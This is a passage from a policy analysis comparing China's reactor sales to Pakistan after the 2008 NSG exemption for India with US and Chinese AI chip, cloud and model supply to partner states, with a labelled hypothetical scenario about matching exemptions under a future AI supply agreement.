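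The exemption was also probably more than an excuse. China did not agree to the reactors Musharraf was pressing for in 2006, though its legal arguments were at least as strong then. The exemption may well explain why it became more willing afterwards, because Chinese officials reportedly mentioned it themselves and it weakened the position of the government most likely to object. But at about the same time, the Khan scandal was fading and CNNC was running out of work in Pakistan, and the public evidence does not clearly show how much each of these causes mattered.

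The exemption most likely hastened the sale of Chashma 3 and 4 and made it politically easier for China. If the NSG had refused India in 2008, China would probably still have sold Pakistan at least two more reactors by the mid-2010s, though perhaps after a longer delay and against stronger opposition. This conclusion is tentative. A Chinese document from 2006 or 2007 rejecting the sale because of the NSG's rule would make it much more plausible that China would not have sold the reactors without the exemption. A signed commitment to the sale from those years would nearly refute that claim.

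The exemption probably mattered less for the Karachi reactors. By 2013 China had a large new design to export and had already sold two reactors over the objections of other suppliers, so it could rely on its own precedent.

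## American and Chinese AI supply to partner states

American limits on AI chip exports are national rules that China never accepted, so China breaks no promise when Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, offers hardware to a country that the United States restricts. The reactor sales to Pakistan were different because China had joined the NSG and had to interpret the group's rule in a way that allowed them.

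The United States and China have no common rule on AI supply, so neither can make an exemption, or a counter-exemption, in the sense used for the nuclear cases. The record up to December 2026 can only show whether China supplied AI to one country because the United States had permitted supply to another, which is a looser form of matching.

### Rules that bind both powers

No treaty or suppliers' group that includes both the United States and China decides which countries may buy AI chips or models, though several proposals would create such a rule. The nearest equivalent to the NSG is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose lists include some computers and chips, but China is not a member and each member makes its own licensing decisions.

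World Trade Organization rules bind both the United States and China, but they mainly limit a government's right to restrict exports, with a broad exception for security. They would not stop a Chinese company from selling chips to anyone. China used the rules in December 2022 to challenge the American chip controls.

The United States claims some authority over Chinese sales. In May 2025 it warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export law, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. Malaysia was nonetheless considering Huawei chips for a $494 million national AI project in September 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). Buyers of these chips bear part of the legal risk, whereas the other nuclear suppliers directed their complaints about Chashma at China, the seller.

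### From country tiers back to country groups

In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule, which sorted all countries into tiers, covered both advanced chips and the weights of some closed AI models (the trained numbers that make a model work).

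The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes had almost no chance of a licence. Every other country was limited to about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, though companies that passed a security review could buy more. A government could double its country's limit by making a security agreement with Washington.

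India and Pakistan both fell into the middle tier. The United States had spent three years moving India out of the nuclear export class it shared with Pakistan, and now it grouped the two together again for AI exports. The middle tier resembled the common criteria that the Carnegie analysts had proposed for nuclear trade, since every country in it faced the same terms and could earn better ones, but the United States had written those terms alone.

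The tiers were never fully applied. After protests from industry and American partners, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026.

In the meantime BIS went back to older country groups. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that BIS enforced the chip licence requirement mainly for destinations in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Pakistan is in D:4, which covers countries that raise missile technology concerns. India is in none of the three, and since 2018 it has been in A:5, a favoured group of mostly American allies. Pakistani buyers therefore still needed a licence for advanced chips, while Indian buyers generally did not.

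The withdrawal of the tiers is the closest AI parallel to September 2008, because an American decision again left India with easier access than Pakistan. This time, however, the United States was dropping a rule for most of the world rather than singling India out. Neither Pakistan nor China is publicly known to have demanded equal treatment in response.

### Chips for China and the rule of November 2026

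The United States also sells AI chips to China itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents would be refused, and introduced case-by-case review. The H200 is older and slower than the best chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Dunya News' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported a House committee's later finding that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months. The figure includes approved chips whether or not they were delivered.

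American chip sales to China could help China supply its own partners. Each American chip that a Chinese company installs might free a Huawei chip for export, much as imported uranium can free a country's own uranium for weapons. In 2026 the effect was probably small, because Chinese demand for Huawei's chips still exceeded what the company could make.

Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the older controls did little to prevent. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

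Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Large AI data centres hold many times that number.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except in qualifying sales to American-owned companies. India is not among these countries. Johnson (2026) writes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in the five countries would divert chips.

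Nvidia responded within days by telling the server makers Dell and Supermicro to freeze orders for the four Asian countries on the list, according to The News International's *Nvidia halts server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026).

### Licences for the Gulf

While it restricted some countries, the United States gave the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia much better access to AI chips. President Donald Trump announced AI agreements during a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the policy "Compute Diplomacy". The preliminary agreement with the UAE envisaged hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips.

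The first large approvals for local companies came on 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). In *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, Hawkins reports that people familiar with the decision declined to describe the conditions. India's 2008 commitments, by contrast, were public, and other governments could compare them with what Pakistan might offer.

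The 35,000 chips were the most each company could buy. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under earlier American licences. That September, it had also received permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. The A100 is a much older chip than the GB300, so 21,500 A100s have far less computing power than 35,000 GB300s.

The United States seems to have set equal ceilings for G42 and Humain in order to treat the UAE and Saudi Arabia alike. The two countries compete to become the region's centre for AI, and a larger allowance for one would have given the other a grievance and perhaps a reason to ask China to make up the difference. However, the public statements do not explain the number, and the two companies may simply have asked for similar quantities.

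### The Emirati exception of July 2026

The parity between the two Gulf states did not last. On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE into group A:5, where India already was, and removed the licence requirement for approved buyers of AI chips. The conditions in the Federal Register are fairly strict:

- The final recipient and every end user must be on an approved list.
- Emirati government agencies qualify, but state-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify automatically.
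- Two Emirati AI companies have approval until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.
- American AI companies on the list, and their subsidiaries in the UAE, may also receive chips without a licence.

Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the two Emirati companies as G42 and Core42. The American companies listed include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

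These terms apply to named recipients, much as item-specific safeguards apply to named reactors. But the supplier checks compliance itself. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and no international agency inspects the data centres.

This decision resembles India's nuclear exemption more closely than any other American decision on AI. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in the group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. The United States therefore gave one named partner a status without requiring the usual qualification. Its reasons were largely strategic, as they had been with India. BIS cited the UAE's investments in the United States and its help against Iran, including during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026.

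The procedure for the Emirati rule was much simpler than the one for India's exemption in 2008. India's exemption required a consensus of all NSG members and came three years after the first American promise. The Emirati rule came 14 months after the May 2025 agreement and took effect without public notice or comment. China had no vote on it, so it could not later expect something in return for its consent.

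In the United States, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, citing both reports that sensitive technology might leak to China and the stake that the Emirati royal behind G42 had bought in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Earlier licences for G42 had also been contentious because the company might serve Chinese customers. The critics feared that China would gain access to the chips, not that it would copy the exception.

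Saudi Arabia stayed outside the favoured group, which left it worse off than the neighbouring UAE. It may be the country most likely to ask another supplier for a comparable arrangement, but China is not publicly known to have made it an offer in response to the July rule. Iran is a closer counterpart to Pakistan because it is the UAE's adversary and has long-standing ties with China, but there is no public evidence that China responded by promising it AI chips either.

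### Complete systems and rented models

The United States also wants to export complete AI systems. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The government would support approved packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated aim was to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The programme itself does not count as supply, because a package is only an offer until a buyer signs for it.

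Washington may also demand some exclusivity. Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (August 2026) reported that the United States planned to tell its partners to choose between it and China. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. India's nuclear exemption had no such condition, and India went on buying Russian reactors. An exclusive American offer pushes Chinese suppliers out of a country, so China is unlikely to match it there.

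Partners that rent American models also depend on decisions in Washington. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October 2026 Lawfare article. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A foreign government or company that relied on those models would have lost them for nearly three weeks. A finished reactor is much harder for its supplier to take back, although the buyer still needs fuel and spare parts.

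*From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), an essay in a Pakistani magazine, compares American AI supply with President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. Ahmad asks whether poorer countries will own AI or only rent it. The June withdrawal gives those countries a practical reason to care about the difference.

### Huawei's chips abroad

Huawei has announced, considered or postponed more AI chip exports than it is known to have delivered. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister said the country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware by 2026, and her office withdrew the statement the next day. Later reports were also mostly about plans.

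| Date | Offer | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3,000 units of Ascend hardware in Malaysia | Announced, then withdrawn |
| June 2026 | Ascend chips in Latin America | Under consideration |
| September 2026 | Chips for Malaysia's national AI project | Under consideration |
| September 2026 | Global sale of AI chips | Shelved |
| November 2026 | Cluster in southern China for foreign customers | Running |
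| 30 November 2026 | Cloud access to Ascend 950 chips for overseas customers | On sale |

The head of Huawei's cloud business in Latin America told Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, that the company was considering using its Ascend chips in the region. In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) named Malaysia and Egypt as markets Huawei was exploring. Four days later, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had paused its plans to sell chips worldwide.

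In 2006 China probably had the industrial capacity to build more reactors for Pakistan, but its obligations to the NSG may have held it back. In 2026 no international obligation stopped Huawei from exporting chips, but it did not have enough of them. An American permission for another country does not increase Huawei's supply.

Huawei has since turned from selling its chips to selling access to them. In November, it and several other Chinese companies started up a computing cluster in a coastal city in southern China to serve foreign customers. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). On 30 November, Huawei's cloud division began selling access to its Ascend 950 computing service overseas, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service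 to overseas markets* (2026).

Hosting chips in China makes sense for a supplier that is short of them, because it can use them to serve Chinese customers when foreign demand is low and it keeps control of the hardware. The buyer gets computing power quickly but no data centre of its own, and it depends on China much as a customer of an American cloud company depends on the United States.

### Open-weight models, credit and a proposed world body

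Chinese companies have spread AI most widely through open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. DeepSeek and Alibaba have both released such models. Users need no permission from the Chinese government, which cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

India was among the early users of China's open models. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released a model that matched some of the best American ones, India's technology minister said that the country would host it on Indian servers. China offers these models to everyone on the same terms, including Pakistan's rival India, so it cannot use them to compensate Pakistan.

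A government can run a Chinese model on American chips, as many companies do with Nvidia hardware. A single system can therefore combine both patrons' products, which makes it harder to say which of them has supplied a country with AI.

China also has a long record of lending for digital infrastructure. Huawei built a camera and police network in Islamabad with a Chinese loan, and it opened in 2016. Senegal opened a national data centre in 2021 with Chinese credit and Huawei equipment. Both projects predate the first American controls on AI chips, which were introduced in October 2022, so they are evidence of what China would have supplied without any American permission to match. It is unclear whether China now lends on similar terms for AI chips. Such loans would be important for Pakistan, which relied on China to finance about four fifths of the cost of its recent reactors.

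On 26 July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He presented it as a way to share the benefits of AI and help developing countries. The organisation might give China a forum to arrange supply and win support, but joining a body for sharing technology would not in itself oblige China to refuse exports to anyone.

### American offers to India

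The United States has mainly offered India easy access to a commercial market. In February 2025 Trump and Prime Minister Modi agreed to prepare a plan for large-scale American-origin AI infrastructure in India. A year later, after a long dispute over tariffs, the two governments published a trade framework in which they promised to increase trade in AI chips and other data centre equipment. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want secure supply chains for chips and AI.

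These are statements of intent. American companies have announced more definite investments, though these are also mostly in the future. In late 2025 Google promised about $15 billion for an AI centre in southern India, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure across the country. By then the Indian government had arranged access to more than 38,000 AI processors, mainly from American designers, for local researchers and companies.

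None of this required special permission from other governments. India's favourable place in the American country groups came partly from its entry into the export control regimes, a step the United States had supported after the 2008 nuclear exemption. The exemption may therefore have helped India's access to AI chips, but indirectly and along with many other improvements in US-Indian relations.

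The leaders' statement of February 2025 mentions Pakistan in connection with terrorism, not AI. American officials cite competition with China as a reason to export AI, but they are not publicly known to have used Chinese supply to Pakistan to justify an offer to India.

### Chinese and American dealings with Pakistan

The largest AI project in Pakistan with a known Chinese connection is Karakoram-01, a data centre campus in Islamabad. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif opened it on 24 July 2026. Mari Energies, a Pakistani energy company, owns most of the campus's developer, Sky47, according to *PM Shehbaz Launches Pakistan's First AI-Ready Data Center Campus* (Bilal, 2026). The campus offers cloud services and AI computing to government bodies, banks and other users who want to keep their data in Pakistan.

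Telecompaper's *ZTE, SKY47 launch Karakoram-01 AI-ready data centre campus in Pakistan* names ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, as a partner in the launch. The announcements do not identify the AI chips or give their number, so they show only that a Chinese company took part in a Pakistani project. If the chips are American, exporting them probably required a licence, because Pakistan is in group D:4. If they are Chinese, they would be among the few known examples of Chinese AI chips abroad.

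Other Chinese agreements with Pakistan are at an earlier stage. On 16 October 2026 Huawei signed a memorandum with Sindh, the province that includes Karachi. Sindh's chief minister proposed a plan for a government cloud with AI computing, a flood warning platform and a training centre for the first year (The Express Tribune, *Sindh taps Huawei to build an AI-powered future*, 2026). A day earlier Sindh had signed a memorandum with a Chinese industrial e-commerce company covering "green data centres" and digital services (富, *Chinese firm signs deal on data centres, digital services with Pakistan*, 2026). In August, Punjab province had announced wider AI cooperation with Huawei (The Express Tribune, *Punjab, Huawei to expand AI cooperation*, 2026).

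A memorandum of this kind usually does not commit anyone to deliver anything. Provinces and companies signed these memoranda, whereas the two national governments arranged the reactor sales. The Sindh agreement may lead to a large purchase, but so far Beijing has not publicly promised Pakistan a fixed quantity of AI chips or a loan to pay for them.

Those involved did not present the projects as an answer to India either. In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *Pakistan inaugurates largest domestic AI data facility* (2026), Sharif talked about public services and technological capability, and Sindh's chief minister talked about floods, urban management and job skills for young people. In October 2008, by contrast, Pakistan's foreign minister announced the Chashma reactors and complained in the same appearance about discrimination in India's favour.

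Pakistan has not given up on American technology either. Geo News' *Tech cooperation with US 'necessity, not a choice'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Pakistan's ambassador in Washington, Rizwan Saeed Sheikh, called technology ties with the United States "a necessity, not a choice" at an event in Dallas where Pakistani software companies met American investors. But he was appealing for business, and there is no publicly known American offer of chips to Pakistan on the scale of those to the Gulf.

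The United States has not ruled out such an offer, although it did rule out a nuclear agreement when Pakistan asked for one in 2008. American companies can apply for licences to sell chips to Pakistan, and Pakistani buyers can meanwhile rent computing power or download open models. Pakistan is therefore much less excluded from the AI market than it was from the nuclear market, where only China was willing to sell it a reactor. A partner with several suppliers has less reason to demand that its patron match a rival's favour.

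### Whether Chinese supply followed American permission

Some Chinese and Pakistani steps came soon after American ones. As with the reactor announcement of October 2008, this timing is weak evidence of a reaction, and in each case there is a reason to doubt the link.

| American step | Later step | Gap | Reason to doubt a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025: drops the country tiers | Malaysia announces Huawei hardware | 6 days | Too short to arrange such a project |
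| 23 July 2025: orders the AI export programme | China proposes a world AI body | 3 days | Li spoke at an annual conference |
| 10 July 2026: frees approved Emirati buyers from chip licences | Pakistan opens Karakoram-01 | 14 days | Mari Energies had announced its AI platform in January |
| 19 November 2026: requires licences for five more countries | Huawei sells cloud access overseas | 11 days | A cluster for foreign customers was already running |

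The last American step was also a restriction, so if it helped Huawei, it did so by making American chips harder to get. Malaysia shows how this could happen. Its government was already considering Huawei chips in September, and two months later the United States imposed a licence requirement and Nvidia froze shipments. If Malaysia ordered Huawei chips in 2027, the licence requirement and the freeze would be a likelier explanation than anything the United States had allowed India or the UAE.

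China's influence on American supply decisions is better documented than the reverse. A stated aim of the July 2025 order was to keep other countries from depending on Chinese AI. When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, it still described the United States as committed to "the global adoption of American technology" (BIS 2026). American officials expect China to supply whoever they turn away, and they have used this as an argument for selling first.

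The two powers are competing for customers. Each offers AI to any country that might buy it, within limits it sets itself, and neither needs the other's conduct as an excuse. As of December 2026, China was not publicly known to have justified supplying AI to a partner by citing an American permission for another country. Chinese officials may have made the argument in private, as they reportedly did about the Chashma reactors in 2010. But in 2010 they needed a justification, because China had accepted a rule against the sale. It has accepted no such rule for AI chips, so the lack of public references to American precedents is weak evidence of whether China would match an exemption if one existed.

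## How matching exemptions could arise under an AI agreement

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but neither has promised to limit what it supplies to partners. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the channel, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", was due to meet by November. In November, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side explained how this would work.

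A shared rule on supply would have to go much further. Researchers have published proposals for such rules, and some are detailed enough to show where an exemption could arise.

### Existing projects, exemptions and outsiders in three proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at every mental task until the risks are under control. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any smaller run above 10²² FLOP.

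Existing projects would get little protection. Developers could keep running models trained before the treaty, because many are public and nobody can recall them, but could train them further with at most 10²³ FLOP. Each government would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared sites and submit a register of them. This duty would apply regardless of when a cluster was ordered, so a contract signed before the treaty would not exempt a new cluster from monitoring.

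The treaty would allow exemptions for certain kinds of activity. A technical body could approve "carveouts" for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above the limit. An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would oversee this body, and either country could veto a carveout. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to states outside the treaty, but those states could still rent chips inside a member state, where monitors would check how the chips were used. The commentary mentions a ban on such rentals only as a further option.

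*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only this treaty includes a restriction on outsiders' cloud access. Because even that restriction is optional, a patron helping an outside partner without sending it chips would face few obstacles under any of the eight.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" among suppliers. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to comply with its safeguards. Any country could qualify, and one that failed could try again, so the plan would apply common criteria rather than exempt one named state, as the NSG did. The restriction applies to exports, so a country would keep the chips it already owned. Belfield expects those chips to become outdated within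 years or even months, which would leave the country dependent on new purchases.

Belfield concedes that large importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent the agreement. China is a bigger difficulty. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin as a group of American allies without China, because of general hostility, fear of espionage and Chinese anger at the chip controls. China would then not have accepted any rule, so its sales would again need no exemption.

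In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) discusses how such limits should end. Finke imagines NATO's members and China agreeing to cap the computation used in training, while some states with less AI capability stay out. The cap would hold for a fixed period, and a new organisation would then set conditions for raising it. A higher cap would apply to all signatories at once, so a partner could use more computation without needing an exemption. But if a state outside the treaty acquired enough chips to train a model at the limit, members might want to withdraw to stay ahead of it.

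### An invented scenario

A dispute like the one over Chashma would arise most easily under a simpler rule that exempts existing contracts and lets members interpret them. In this hypothetical scenario, countries A and B are rivals. A is a partner of the United States and B is a partner of China, and both bar foreigners from their military data centres.

In January 2028, the United States and China bring a shared limit on the supply of computing power into force. Neither will give a country more computing power than 10,000 H100s, whether as chips or through the cloud, unless that country opens all its large data centres to international inspectors. They choose 10,000 because a site of that size draws about 10 megawatts, and satellites can reliably find data centres larger than that, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Agreements made before 2028 are exempt. A joint council runs the system,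 and each country has one vote.

In March 2029, the United States wants to build a data centre with 100,000 H100s in country A. It needs China's consent, and China asks for the same permission in country B. The United States refuses because B has passed sensitive technology to others. It then announces that the rule does not apply to its data centre in A, because an American company will own and run it and the computing power will therefore stay American.

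China has much more bargaining power in a council of two than it had in the NSG in 2008, when it would have had to hold out almost alone against pressure from Washington and a growing consensus. It can demand an equal exemption in return for its vote, so the two powers might often agree on two exemptions in a single bargain. They fail to do so in this case only because one of them objects to the other's partner.

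In May 2029, China points to a 2026 contract in which a Chinese cloud company promised B's government "computing services as required" for ten years. B was using the equivalent of 5,000 H100s when the rule took effect. China says the contract also covers a new cluster of 100,000 that it will build on its own territory and reserve for B. The United States replies that the contract covers only what B was already using. Like the NSG's grandfather clause, the rule does not define "agreement". China's argument is somewhat better than it was over Chashma, though, because a promise of services "as required" suggests that B's use was expected to grow.

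In June 2029, the council meets over the dispute and splits one to one. Inspectors can count the chips in the new cluster, but they have no authority to interpret the contract. The treaty by Scher and colleagues could deadlock in the same way, because its council acts by consensus and either power could block a finding against itself. The Chinese cluster starts up in September with the dispute unresolved.

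In early 2030, a third patron, Country C, has accepted the rule and owns large data centres full of American chips. A fourth country, D, asks to rent more of them than the rule allows. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that no developer based outside the United States and China had trained a frontier model by 30 July 2026, so C would probably have to offer D an American or Chinese one. C can refuse D, or cite A and B as precedents and sign the contract.

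A patron makes a matching exemption when it gains more from the sale and from parity than it loses from censure and the harm to the rule. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented case | Gain | Parity | Harm to rule | Censure | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, before the American exemption | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| China, after the American exemption | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Country C, after the American exemption | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
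| Country C, after the American and Chinese exemptions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | +1 |

China's gain from supplying B is small because its companies are short of chips, so it would not supply B without the American exemption. If it had chips to spare and its gain were 9, it would supply B anyway and use the American exemption only as an excuse.

Country C doesn't sign after the first exemption but does after the second, so China's decision affects C as well as B. The United States could still stop C by threatening to end chip sales to it. If the threat raised the harm from censure from 2 to 4, C's balance would fall to −1. But the threat might drive C to Chinese suppliers, and the United States would have to make the threat while defending its own exemption for A.

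### How AI differs from reactors

Other suppliers knew about Chashma 3 for more than two years before construction began, and the reactor took more than five further years to connect to the grid. Data centres take much less time to build. Finke cites a record of about four months for a frontier data centre and a fastest planned time of 12 months for a one-gigawatt data centre. This speed makes matching exemptions more likely, because a patron can finish a cluster before its rival has organised any opposition.

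AI chips are also harder to inspect than reactors. The same chip can train a new model or run an old one, and a visitor cannot tell which by looking at it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that American export controls assume someone can verify how a buyer uses chips after the sale, but provide no way to do so. The chips are also difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI located the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources.

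A patron could therefore match an exemption quietly and escape censure, which also makes matching more likely. A secret favour is worth less to a partner that wants public equality with its rival, but it may be enough for one that mainly wants the computing power. Secrecy also means that a patron might match an exemption its rival never made, because it could not rule one out. This danger was slight in the reactor trade, where everyone could see the buildings. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could help provide this confidence.

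Model weights are the hardest kind of supply to reverse, because the patron cannot take back a copy. A copy also costs almost nothing to make, which makes matching more likely. But patrons have good reason to hesitate, because the partner could pass the weights on or have them stolen, and the patron's rival might then get the model.

Cloud access is easy to grant and withdraw. The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models also cut off companies that used them through the big cloud platforms, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The United States also made ad hoc exemptions for trusted partners that month, so it could restore access to some users and not others. A patron can match a rival patron's favour by offering cloud access without a long commitment, which makes matching more likely and easier to reverse. But after the June 2026 order, a partner may not accept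 rented computing power as equal to a data centre on its own rival's soil.

Chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, whereas the old Canadian reactor at Karachi ran for half a century. A patron can therefore end an exemption by refusing to sell replacement chips. The United States has more of this power than China because a few companies in the United States and allied countries control many steps of chip production. Belfield counts one to three companies at many of these steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's list. Replacement also reopens the question of what an old contract covers. If the contract was for 50,000 chips, the patron may claim the right to replace them with 50,000 far faster ones, much as China went from small reactors at Chashma to large ones at Karachi.

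Governments arranged the Chashma sales, but private companies sign many AI contracts, often in secret and for whatever amount the customer turns out to need. A patron looking for an old contract to cite would have many to choose from, and it could say that a company had acted on its own. This makes matching more likely, but the effect on reversal is less clear. A government can order its companies to stop, but they will lobby against the order if they would lose a large customer.

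Capabilities change within months as well. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a year 100,000 chips could do what takes 300,000 today, so an exemption defined by a number of chips would permit more capable AI each year without any new decision.

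Delay also does more harm when AI is progressing quickly. China could probably let Pakistan wait during the three years the NSG spent considering India, but a country that waited that long for AI would miss several generations of models. A patron is therefore more likely to match an exemption, and to do so soon. An exemption that gives access to a particular model may matter less over time, because the model loses value quickly once better ones appear, but the partner keeps whatever it has built or learned with it.

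Most of these differences make matching exemptions more likely than they were in the reactor trade. Cloud computing and the short life of chips also make such exemptions easier to undo, provided that the patron supplies computing power and keeps the model weights in its own country.

### Whether matching could do good

Matching exemptions might sometimes keep an agreement alive. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Exempting only American partners would put China's side at a similar disadvantage, and China might leave. If a Chinese partner gets the same exemption as an American one, China has less reason to leave, and neither partner gains a sudden advantage over the other. Inspectors may also benefit if the exempt site is open to them, as at Chashma.

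The argument is reasonable if the rule is meant to preserve a balance between rivals, because two equal exemptions may roughly cancel out. It fails if the rule is meant to prevent an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that each exempt data centre had a 1 percent chance per year of producing an AI system that nobody could control. Two such data centres would have a combined chance of about 2 percent, even if they belonged to opposite sides. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for this sort of danger because they believe that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Matching may also extend beyond two exemptions. In the scenario, C signed only after China had followed the United States, and C may be less careful than either.

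Matching is easiest to defend when the exempt data centre only runs existing models and inspectors can check this. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let every member do this anyway. Even this carries some risk because, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), much of the danger will probably come from further training and use of existing models.

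### Remedies from the Chashma dispute

Before the rule takes effect, each government would make a dated list of the existing contracts it wants to protect, with the customer, the amount of computing power and the end date for each. A congressman asked for a similar list before China joined the NSG, and it might have settled the later argument. In the scenario, China would have had to either list 5,000 H100s for B or openly claim more while the United States could still refuse to sign.

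The list would reveal customers and prices, and perhaps military projects. It would also tempt both sides to sign large contracts before the deadline, much as China signed for Chashma 2 just before it joined the NSG. They could prevent this by setting the deadline at a date before their talks began. A false list might be hard to detect, since Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of frontier chips have no known owner. A patron that already planned to expand its supply to a partner would refuse to provide a list, because it would lose its best excuse for the expansion.

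The rule could define "agreement" to protect only contracts that commit the supplier to a stated amount of computing power by a stated date. Anything more, including an upgrade to faster chips, would need new permission. This would defeat China's claim about B, and it would take little effort to enforce once the wording was settled.

However, cloud customers often pay for what they use, so a strict definition would also limit hospitals and banks whose needs had grown. The United States might dislike this as much as China would, because American cloud companies do so much business abroad. Vague wording can also help two governments to sign, because each expects to read it in its own favour, so insisting on a precise definition might leave negotiators with no agreement.

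Belfield's plan would open the criteria to all countries, so A and B would face the same test and neither patron would have to ask for a favour. B could still feel wronged if it failed, but it would know what it had to change. The drawback is that more countries would qualify for large amounts of computing power than under a rule with one or two exceptions, and each would need inspections.

A patron would also lose the ability to reward a friend with access that others cannot get. The United States would probably object if B met the criteria, and China would object to criteria that American allies had written without its involvement. The two powers would also have to settle the criteria before the first exemption, because A, like India after 2008, would have no reason to accept a stricter test once it had its data centre.

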